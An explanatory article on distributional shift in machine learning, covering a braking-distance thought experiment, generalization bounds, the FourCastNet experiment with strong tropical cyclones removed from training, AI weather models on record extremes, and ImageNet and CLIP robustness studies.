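# How distributional shift makes learned systems fail even when their loss function is right

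## Why a correct loss function does not settle behaviour on unseen inputs

Distributional shift is any difference between the inputs a machine-learning system receives in training and those it receives in use. For example, a spam filter built four years ago now faces new kinds of spam, and a diagnostic program may move to a hospital with different scanners. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela et al., 2009) describes such shift as present in most practical applications. It can make a system fail badly even when the loss function is correct, because a loss function shapes behaviour only on the inputs it is applied to, and nobody can apply it to every possible input.

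A predictor is a rule that turns an input into an answer, such as a photograph into the name of an animal. In machine learning, an engineer collects examples with known answers and chooses a loss function, which scores each answer the system gives, with lower scores being better. A computer then adjusts the rule to make the average score over the examples, called the average training loss, as low as it can. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a reward replaces the loss, and higher is better. Before release, the engineer normally checks the rule on a held-out test set, which contains examples from the same collection that were not used in training.

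The training distribution describes which kinds of input occur in training and how often. The deployment distribution describes the same for inputs in use. An input is out-of-distribution if the training data contain few or no inputs of its kind. Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the kinds of input that occur in deployment.

AI safety researchers use the term "outer alignment" for having the right loss. As a working definition, a system is outer-aligned if its loss ranks answers correctly on every input, so that a system minimising that loss everywhere would do what its designers want. Researchers dispute this definition. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, for instance, ties the term to the limit of perfect training and infinite data. Actual training minimises the loss on a finite set of examples rather than everywhere.

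### Two rules with a perfect score

Suppose a carmaker wants to predict braking distance. The inputs are the car's speed v, in metres per second, and the temperature of the road. The answer is the number of metres the car needs to stop. On a dry road that is about v²/14, and on ice about v²/2, since ice offers roughly a seventh of the grip. (Assume that every road below freezing is icy.) All the test drives took place above freezing. Training might produce either of two rules:

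- Rule A gives v²/14 at every temperature.
- Rule B gives v²/14 above freezing and v²/2 on ice.

Both have a training loss of zero. At 20 m/s on ice, Rule A gives 29 metres, and the car needs 200.

Changing the loss function would not separate Rule A from Rule B. Squared error penalises the square of each miss, and absolute error penalises its size in metres. Because an underestimate can kill someone while an overestimate only wastes road, an engineer might multiply the penalty for underestimates by a hundred. But Rule A never misses on the training data, so its loss is zero in all three cases.

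The argument also holds when the losses are not zero. With noisy measurements, both rules might have an average loss of 2 m², but their losses would still be equal, because a loss function takes in only the predictor's answer and the correct answer, and the two rules give identical answers on every training input. All three losses are also correct on ice. Given an icy example, each would assign Rule B a lower loss than Rule A, so a predictor trained with any of them is outer-aligned.

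For simplicity, this example includes only cars travelling at 20 m/s, in both training and deployment, and 1% of the deployment inputs are icy. On the icy inputs, Rule A's prediction is 171.4 metres too short, a squared error of about 29,388 m². It is exact on the rest, so its mean squared error in deployment is 1% of 29,388, or about 294 m².

Rule A's mean absolute error, however, is only 1.7 metres, which is better than that of a harmless rule that overestimates every distance by two metres. Mean squared error ranks the harmless rule first, at 4 m² against 294 m² for Rule A. The choice of loss therefore matters, but only when there are icy inputs to score. The 1.7-metre figure measures average-case performance, which is how well a system does over typical inputs, while the 171-metre error measures worst-case performance, which is how badly it does on its worst input.

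The held-out test set does not help here because it is designed to detect memorisation. A predictor that memorised its training examples and returned zero metres for any other input would have a perfect training loss but fail the held-out test. Rule A passes because the held-out drives also took place above freezing. A larger held-out set gives a tighter bound on the error rate, but only for the distribution that supplied the examples. For instance, 10,000 held-out examples without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate on that distribution is below about 0.03%.

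Theorists usually derive guarantees of this sort from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample strays from the true average. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality does not hold when training and test inputs come from different distributions, so the standard bound on a classifier's error does not hold either. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the loss in deployment as the loss on the training distribution plus a term for the change in distribution. For Rule A, that term accounts for the entire 294 m².

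### How much a change in the inputs can cost

Sometimes that price has a ceiling. Let p(x) be the share of training inputs of kind x, let q(x) be their share in deployment, and let ℓ(x) be the loss of some rule on them, which is never negative. Suppose that the correct answers stay the same, and that no kind of input is more than C times as common in deployment as in training, so that q(x) ≤ C·p(x) for every x. Then:

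deployment loss = Σ q(x)·ℓ(x) ≤ Σ C·p(x)·ℓ(x) = C × training loss

If C is 10, a rule with a training loss of 0.5 m² cannot exceed 5 m² in deployment. For Rule A, the outcome depends on how much ice the training distribution contains, with deployment fixed at 1%:

| Icy share of training inputs | C | Rule A's training loss | Ceiling on its deployment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 294 m² | 294 m² |
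| 0.1% | 10 | 29.4 m² | 294 m² |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 0.294 m² | 294 m² |
| none | no finite value | 0 | none |

The ceiling is exact in the upper three rows because all of Rule A's loss comes from the inputs whose frequency rises by the factor C. The rows differ in how visible the fault is in training. A training loss of 29.4 m² would lead an engineer to look for the cause, while 0.294 m² could pass for measurement noise.

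"Training loss" in this derivation means the average over the whole training distribution, but an engineer has only a sample from it. If one training input in 100,000 is icy, a sample of 10,000 contains no icy inputs about nine times in ten. The measured loss is then zero, although the bound still holds for the average over the whole distribution.

In the bottom row the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0, so no finite C exists and the bound guarantees nothing. Zhao gives a short proof that no other bound can do better without further assumptions. Suppose a region of inputs never occurs in training but does occur in deployment, and imagine two worlds whose correct answers agree outside the region and conflict inside it. The training data are identical in both worlds, so any learning method produces the same predictor in both, and that predictor is wrong inside the region in at least one of them. For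 the carmaker, one might be the ordinary world and the other a country where every car has studded tyres that grip ice as well as tarmac. Data from drives above freezing cannot show which one the car is in. Rule A is dangerous in the ordinary world but right in the country of studded tyres, where Rule B allows 200 metres for a stop that needs only 29.

Someone who observes a finished system faces the same problem as someone who trains one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who sees what an AI system does and wants to predict its choices in new conditions. If nothing links the goal the system pursues to the goal its designers can measure, the observer cannot infer anything about its choices out of distribution. Suitable assumptions about that link can limit the uncertainty.

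When some deployment inputs are rare in training but not absent, statisticians can use importance weighting. They multiply the loss on each training example by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its frequency in deployment to its frequency in training, so that the weighted training average equals the deployment average in expectation. If ice makes up 0.1% of training and 1% of deployment, each icy example gets a weight of 10 and each dry one a weight of about 0.99. Rule A's weighted training loss is then 0.001 × 10 × 29,388 ≈ 294 m², which equals its expected loss on the road.

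Weighting becomes unreliable when icy inputs are rare in the training data. If one input in 100,000 is icy, each icy example gets a weight of 1,000. A sample of 10,000 usually contains no icy examples, so the weighted estimate is zero. About one sample in eleven contains exactly one, and the estimate is then about 2,940 m², ten times too high. The estimate is correct when averaged over many samples, but it is wrong in nearly every individual sample. If the data contain no icy examples at all, even a weight of a million has no effect, just like the hundredfold penalty.

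Even with decent coverage, weighting has limited benefits. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira show that it removes a bias that arises when the model is too simple to express the true relation, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Weighting makes the line fit the part of the curve where the model will be used. In the same book, Amos Storkey argues that a model rich enough to express the whole curve gains nothing fundamental from weighting, because the right answer for a given input does not depend on how common the input is. He is right, but this does not help the carmaker, because the July data contain no examples of ice from which the model could learn the right answer, even though that answer is the same in January.

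### Changes in the inputs, in the answers and in the relation between them

Both the bound and the weighting assumed that only the mix of inputs changes. This is called covariate shift, "covariate" being a statistical term for an input. Storkey illustrates it with a forecast of lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk that goes with a given habit. Winter likewise changes the mix of inputs to the braking predictor but leaves the relationship between input and outcome unchanged.

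In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the frequency of the answers changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. This happens constantly in spam filtering. Suppose a word occurs in half of all spam and in one in a hundred honest messages. If a tenth of all mail is spam, a message with that word has an 85% probability of being spam. If the share of spam falls to a hundredth, the probability for the same message drops to 34%. When the new share is known, an engineer can easily correct the filter by putting that figure into Bayes' rule, which combines how common spam is with how typical the word is of spam. When it is unknown, the engineer has to estimate it from the incoming mail.

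Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose the carmaker switches to a cheaper tyre and no sensor records the change. Every stopping distance is now longer at the same speed and temperature, so the old examples are out of date.

These categories depend on the choice of inputs as well as on the world. If the car has no thermometer, winter becomes a concept shift instead of a covariate shift. The predictor then receives only the speed, and speeds are the same all year, but the correct answer for 20 m/s is 29 metres on some days and 200 on others. David Corfield, a philosopher who also wrote for *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, makes the general point that a problem of one kind can result from omitting a feature of how the data arose, and becomes the other kind when that feature is included.

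The best-known theorem in the field has a separate term for each possibility. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, treat predictors that answer yes or no, and measure error as the share of wrong answers. For any rule h in the class H of rules that the learning method can choose from,

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½d + λ

The training error is the share of wrong answers on the training distribution. It is the only term that training tries to reduce directly.

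The quantity d measures how much the inputs have shifted between training and deployment in ways that matter for rules in H. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of deployment inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs. If two rules always agree in training but often disagree in deployment, d is large.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in H achieves. When λ is large, no rule in H has low error in both training and deployment, so training data alone cannot be expected to lead to a rule that works well in deployment.

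The proof compares h with the best joint rule, which is the rule that achieves λ. The deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of the best joint rule plus the share of deployment inputs on which the two rules disagree. That share exceeds their disagreement in training by at most ½d, and their disagreement in training is at most the sum of their training errors. Together, these inequalities show that the deployment error of h is at most its training error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the best joint rule's training and deployment errors.

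In the braking example, suppose the task is to predict whether a car at 20 m/s can stop within 50 metres. Rule A predicts yes at every temperature, Rule B predicts yes except on ice, and H contains only these two rules. Rule A's training error is 0. The rules disagree on none of the training inputs and 1% of the deployment inputs, so ½d is 0.01. Rule B makes no errors in training or deployment, so λ is 0. The upper bound on Rule A's deployment error is therefore 0 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.01, which equals its actual error. The bound for Rule B is also 0.01, even though its actual error is 0. The theorem limits how large the deployment error can be, but it does not show which rule is better.

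Without the thermometer, a rule must give the same answer for every car at 20 m/s. The inputs now look the same in training and deployment, so d is 0. The best available rule answers "yes", which is wrong on 1% of deployment inputs, so λ is 0.01. The total is 0 + 0 + 0.01, with the icy roads now counted in λ instead of d.

It matters which term they fall in. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate d without knowing any correct answers, by training a classifier to tell unlabelled deployment inputs from training inputs and measuring how well it does. This method cannot estimate λ, because λ includes the error in deployment, which cannot be measured without correct answers from deployment. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if both settings share one true labelling rule and H contains it. But the carmaker cannot know whether the country of studded tyres shares the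 labelling rule of its training data.

The theorem's bound stays finite in the case where the ratio C grew without limit, but only because the loss for a wrong yes-or-no answer is at most 1. Inputs that make up 1% of deployment can therefore add at most one percentage point to the error rate. There is no such limit on an error measured in squared metres, or on the harm a mistake can cause.

### What fills the gap

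Training does deliver some answer for icy roads, even with no ice in the data. Whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another that fits the training data equally well is its inductive bias. A small calculation shows it at work. Let the predictor compute

distance = a·v² + b·f·v²

where f is 1 below freezing and 0 above, and a and b are numbers that training adjusts. Rule A has a = 1/14 and b = 0. Rule B has a = 1/14 and b = 3/7. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, nudges each number in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to how strongly the loss responds to it. In every training example f is 0, so the loss does not respond to b at all. This holds for squared error, for the hundredfold penalty and for any other loss on the answers. The number b therefore stays wherever it stood before training began.

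Ordinary methods produce Rule A here. If b starts at zero, as is common for a simple formula like this, training results in Rule A. The customary small penalty on large parameter values also leads to Rule A, because it shrinks b towards zero from any starting point. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the most similar training example, would find a drive at 20 m/s just above freezing and also give 29 metres.

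The penalty on large numbers does separate the two rules, but it favours the wrong one. It can separate them because it is calculated from the rule itself rather than the rule's answers, which makes it an inductive bias written into the training objective.

Corfield connects dataset shift to a philosophical puzzle, Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" from the 1950s. Goodman defined a colour word, "grue", that applies to things first observed before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. The emeralds seen so far support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Like grue, Rule B uses one formula inside the range of experience and another outside it. But Rule B is correct on ice, whereas for emeralds we should believe the plain rule that they are all green.

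A preference for simple rules does not settle which rule to choose, because what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. Goodman observed that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". An engineer who writes braking distance as v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction of the road and g is gravity, can state Rule B as a single formula and treat ice as a road with a low μ. Rule A is then the odd one, because it holds friction fixed whatever the weather. Corfield concludes that background knowledge justifies the step from old cases to new ones. The engineer's background knowledge comes from physics and is not contained in the test drives or the loss.

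Underspecification means that many different predictors do equally well on the training distribution, and experimenters have since measured it in medical predictors. Adding the missing kind of input to the data usually helps, but it is not always enough. Suppose the carmaker does test cars on ice, but only at one track in the far north, and the predictor also receives the car's latitude. "Long distances in the far north" then fits the data as well as "long distances below freezing", but it fails on a cold night in the south. Latitude here is a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in training but not in deployment. Zhao observes that nothing in the training data exposes such a correlation if it is equally strong throughout. Data from tracks in several climates would expose this one. The training data has to cover combinations of circumstances, and the number of combinations grows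 much faster than any budget for test drives.

### From survey statistics to AI safety

Most of these ideas are older than the worry about AI. In 1974 the economist James Heckman proposed a correction for samples whose selection depends on the quantity under study, a persistent problem in surveys. In 2000 Shimodaira proposed reweighting examples to deal with covariate shift. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues based their book on a 2006 workshop for machine-learning researchers. Their examples include spam filters and land mine detection, where a shift mostly reduces accuracy.

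Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought distributional shift into the study of accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or the objective may be right but impractical to check often. In the third case, the formal objective is correct, in the sense that a system with perfect beliefs would behave well, but poor training data or a model that cannot express the truth still leads to harm. The paper places distributional shift in this third category, which generalises the braking example.

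"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a cleaning robot trained on factory floors that uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, or washes the office pets with soap. The paper's main concern is that a system may give no sign of such errors. It cites first-hand experience with speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in the wrong transcription. The paper therefore argues that a system on a new distribution should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly. The second can be much easier to achieve than the first. For example, a braking predictor could raise an alarm at any temperature below those in its training data, even if it had no data on ice.

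Amodei and colleagues also warned that importance weighting has very large or even infinite variance unless the training and test distributions are close. The assumption that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed is strong, and nobody can test it without correct answers from deployment. They wrote that most machine-learning systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract" under which good performance is assured only if the training and test distributions are identical. This condition is rare in practice and hard to check.

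Later work continues to connect research on distribution shift and AI safety. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of shift with specific safety problems, so that methods from one field can be used in the other. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes replacing the single loss with a family of requirements, each with its own loss function, data distribution and threshold for acceptable loss. This makes the data part of the definition of what a system should achieve. A carmaker using this approach would write a separate requirement for icy roads and would have to test braking on ice to check it.

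## A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Weather forecasting provides a real example of the problem the carmaker had with missing ice. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from an AI weather model's training data, left its loss function unchanged, and tested the model on some of the strongest cyclones of recent years. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the historical record contains no example.

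The model, FourCastNet, is a neural network from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It takes in the state of the atmosphere at one moment, described by 20 quantities such as wind and pressure on a worldwide grid, and predicts the state six hours later. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps, with each output becoming the next input. The training data come from ERA5, a record of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reconstructs from observations and a physics-based model.

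FourCastNet's loss is the error of its forecast against ERA5. This is hard to fault, because forecasters want to predict what the atmosphere will actually do. If the pressure at the centre of a hurricane falls to 960 hectopascals (hPa), a forecast of 960 has a lower loss than a forecast of 985, however rare such hurricanes are. When the future is uncertain, a forecast in the middle of the possible outcomes has the lowest squared error on average, which matters when comparing AI models with physics-based ones. But this cannot explain the result of this experiment, because every version of FourCastNet used the same loss function.

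### Five training sets

The lower the pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. For each moment between 1979 and 2015, Sun and colleagues found the lowest sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics. A cut-off of 988 hPa, which in ERA5 roughly marks a Category 3 storm on the five-step hurricane scale, let them remove a quarter of the data. They made four reduced training sets besides the full one:

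| Version | What the researchers removed | Strong cyclones that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | all |
| noTC | moments with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | none |
| Rand | as many moments as in noTC, picked at random from the rest | all |
| noWP | moments below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific | those in other oceans |
| noNA | moments below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic | those in other oceans |

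They trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights, so that one lucky or unlucky run could not decide the outcome. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four high-end processors. The researchers had to train each one from scratch because a ready-made FourCastNet would already have learned from strong cyclones.

Rand is the control. A network trained on a quarter less data might do worse at everything, so a poor result for noTC alone would be weak evidence about the effect of leaving out strong cyclones. Rand's training set is the same size as noTC's and has the same mix of seasons. If Rand forecasts strong storms well and noTC does not, the amount of data cannot be the reason.

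The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which the researchers treated as Category 5. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states per storm, giving 5,100 forecasts for each of the three main versions. They made two such sets of forecasts, one starting a day before each storm crossed 988 hPa and the other a day after.

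### A confident forecast of a mild storm

Full, Rand and noTC scored about equally well on weather over the whole globe, on weather in the tropics and on Category 1 and 2 cyclones. Full and noTC also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well. Those paths depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. A weather agency choosing among the three models by their usual scores would have had no reason to avoid noTC.

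In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours, and its pressure in ERA5 dropped to about 960 hPa. Full and Rand both forecast this rapid strengthening about a day late, and almost all of their runs went below 970 hPa. In every noTC run, Lee weakened from the start and then recovered very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When noTC started from the weak phase, it had some skill for the first day, until the real pressure approached 988 hPa. After that, its forecast storms strengthened much more slowly. When it started from a storm that had already passed the cut-off, it forecast that the storm would weaken, moving back towards the intensities in its training data. A few runs did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. Full and Rand also made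 the storms too weak, but by much less.

Nothing in noTC's output indicated a problem. Forecasters often run a model from many slightly different starting states and take agreement among the runs as a sign of confidence. For Lee, all 255 noTC runs showed the storm weakening at first. In *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the model as confidently predicting mild conditions as a catastrophe approaches. This controlled experiment produced the kind of silent error that Amodei and colleagues warned about. The error is also a false negative, the most harmful kind for anyone deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

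### What carried over from other storms

The two versions trained without strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better. Both forecast strengthening for every test storm in that ocean, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, noWP matched Full on 3 of the 13 storms. Sun and colleagues were surprised, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location, so a network could have learned that strong cyclones happen only in certain places.

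Training on storms outside the tropics did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. The noTC training set contains plenty of midlatitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, so the low values were not new to the network. But midlatitude storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, whose winds peak near the centre. Low pressure nearly always comes with strong wind in the tropics, but the link is weaker farther from the equator.

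noTC failed because its training data didn't show how a tropical cyclone develops once it is strong, not simply because of a limit on the numbers it could output. When trained on strong cyclones in one ocean, the network could apply what it had learned to another ocean, but it could not learn from weak cyclones how strong ones behave.

Sun and colleagues tested whether noTC fails because it has not learned the physics. They checked forecasts against gradient-wind balance, a relation between pressure and wind that real cyclones approximately obey. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, forecasts from both noTC and Full violated this balance, yet Full forecast the strong storms fairly well. Full's success evidently came from training on examples of strong storms, not from satisfying the balance.

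A real storm in Dubai in April 2024 was a less controlled test. It dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that two newer AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm.

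The models may have learned to forecast the rain in Dubai from storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, since the training data contained many of the same type with as much rain or more. The researchers call this "translocation", and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. They did not have the resources to retrain GraphCast or AIFS without the similar storms, so they relied on fine-tuning experiments and on tracing which parts of the globe influence a forecast for Dubai. Translocation is therefore a plausible explanation, but less firmly established than the result for cyclones.

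### Whether newer models do better

FourCastNet was already an old model when Sun and colleagues published, and they chose it partly because it took little compute to train. They expected other models to share its weakness. The largest test of that expectation came in April 2026, when Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place on land went beyond its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same events at neighbouring places.

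GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather mostly beat ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES, when scored on all weather. HRES won at nearly all lead times when only record-breaking events were counted. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, mostly because the models underestimated the event. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

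Critics reply that part of this ceiling comes from the loss. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature will be either 36 °C or 42 °C with equal probability, and that the local record is 40 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 39 °C. Even a model that knew the odds exactly would therefore not forecast a new record, although there is a 50% chance of one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that it is unfair to compare such an average with HRES, which simulates one possible course of the weather and so is not pulled towards the average.

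They therefore compared ensembles, which give a range of outcomes, on heat over land in 2022. Two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and FGN, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on records. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records lay above every run in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN. Much of that gap arose because the physics ensemble's spread was too narrow, since a simple statistical correction reduced its misses to 9–16%. The AI models still gave better probabilities after the correction. Their advantage was smaller when forecasts were checked against weather station measurements, where the physics ensemble missed 62–63% of records and the AI models missed 50–52%.

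The single-forecast models may also contain more information about extremes than their raw forecasts show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts each model's forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method, and finds GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. Wessel and colleagues describe this kind of correction as "in-sample", meaning that it uses data from the same events it is scored on, which a forecaster facing an unprecedented storm does not have.

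Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models' disadvantage on records was largest at short lead times, which averaging does not easily explain. Averaging should matter most many days ahead, when the future is most uncertain. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, note that models trained with squared error smooth extremes more as the lead time grows.

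A local heat record is also a weaker test than the one FourCastNet failed. The temperatures that broke London's record in July 2022 would be unremarkable in much of southern Spain, so a global model has many examples of such heat. Messori and colleagues point out that an event unprecedented in one place need not be unprecedented in the whole training set. A model could therefore forecast local records well and still be unable to extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out such limits.

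The newer models predict a cyclone's location better than its strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN gave better position probabilities than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score from 2025. But FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast. Both had strong cyclones in their training data, so their fault differs from noTC's. ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds, and the models' storms resemble ERA5's even after further training on a sharper dataset. A correction can make up much of the shortfall. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) added a simple one to ECMWF's AI model and matched the best operational forecasts of cyclone intensity.

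The best AI models now forecast record heat at least as well as the physics-based ensemble in most comparisons, so the original finding holds only in a narrower form. None of these studies shows a model forecasting a storm stronger than every storm of its type in its training data. Repeating the removal experiment on GenCast or FGN would directly test whether those models can do this, and in October 2026 Wessel and colleagues still listed such experiments as useful future work.

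### Hybrids and simulated storms

Like the carmaker's hundredfold penalty, a heavier weight on strong cyclones would not have helped noTC, because its training data contained none. Sun and colleagues think adding strong storms simulated with physics-based models is more promising, although it is not yet clear how to fit an artificial cyclone into a realistic global weather pattern.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) make such storms by starting from a real hurricane and using gradient descent to find small changes in the initial weather that lead to a far worse outcome. They turned Hurricane Fiona (2022), which had moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012) and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using these storms as training data. Simulations of warmer climates are another source of unseen extremes,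 but according to Messori and colleagues, training on them remains largely untested as a way to improve forecasts of record-breaking weather.

Hybrids of AI and physics have a longer track record. In Messori and colleagues' review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, hybrids give some of the largest and most consistent gains for extreme weather. Some use machine learning to correct a physics-based forecast. Others use an AI model for the large-scale weather and a physics-based model for the local detail. For the North China floods of July 2023, one hybrid of the second kind extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5. The reviewers caution that hybrids can lose skill in extreme or unusual conditions. Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep running physics-based models alongside AI ones.

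## Image classifiers and the test of data against loss

The cyclone experiment changed a model's training data but kept its loss function. Comparing the two influences also requires an experiment that changes only the loss. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment on image classifiers, which take fairly little compute to retrain and have many labelled test sets.

Most of this work starts from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories such as "payphone" or "rocking chair". The usual loss is cross-entropy, which falls as the classifier gives the correct category a higher probability. This loss ranks answers correctly on any photograph, even one very different from the training data, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier meets the working definition of outer-aligned.

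### A second ImageNet test

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set as similar to the original as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same years, and paid workers on the same platform to check the labels under the same instructions. Classifiers' accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images, and the best classifier fell from 83% to 72%.

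Random variation accounts for about one point in a test of that size. A decade of tuning against the old test set is an unlikely cause, because it should have left the newest classifiers with little gain on new images, and they gained about 1.1 points on the new test for each extra point on the old one. The most likely cause is a small distributional shift. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost to its original level. A slight difference in how workers select photographs can apparently lower accuracy by as much as the field had raised it in five years.

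The new scores rose with the old ones in a nearly straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to see how far this pattern extends. For 219 ImageNet models, after a standard rescaling of both accuracies, a line explained 99.6% of the variation in scores on the new test. The fit was nearly as good for satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the researchers varied the size of the network, the length of training and the share of the data used, from 1% to 80%. These changes moved models along the line but not off it. More data of the same kind improved the models but didn't make them more robust than their accuracy on the original test would predict.

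Where such lines hold, a held-out test overstates accuracy in deployment but still identifies the best model. Miller and colleagues found an exception in Camelyon17, a task of detecting tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Higher accuracy on familiar data can even go with lower accuracy on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took networks already trained on the same slides and retrained only the last layer, for between one and ten passes through the data. As training continued, accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to rise while accuracy at the new one fell. The pattern became much clearer when they added a term to the loss that pushed copies of the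 classifier to rely on different features. They found inverse relations of varying strength in four of five other datasets. When they plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all the networks, the pattern disappeared, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this inverse relation.

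### What made CLIP robust

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers. Its contrastive loss is low when an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a payphone" and picks the closest one.

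CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points on the new ImageNet test, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet classifiers. Years of research on robust training methods had produced no comparable improvement. Learning from language was a plausible explanation, but so was CLIP's training data, which also differed from that of earlier classifiers.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to separate the possible causes. Because a more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, they measured how far a model rises above the line for ordinary ImageNet classifiers:

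effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy the line predicts

For example, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on the old test will have about 63% on the new one (1.11 × 75 − 20.2 ≈ 63). If the model scores 69% on the new test, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues first changed the loss while keeping the images the same. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one model on these images and texts with CLIP's contrastive loss, and another on the same images and their category labels with an ordinary classification loss. Both used the same type of image network. On most of the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy for a given accuracy on ImageNet, and neither came close to the robustness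 of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the contrastive model from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

The second experiment changed the images and compared CLIP with a network trained using nearly no language. It used about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection, which are more varied than ImageNet's. CLIP training on these reached 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted test sets. The researchers trained the other network on the photographs alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier. They obtained labels by searching the captions for category names, which worked for only 11% of the photographs. This network reached 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

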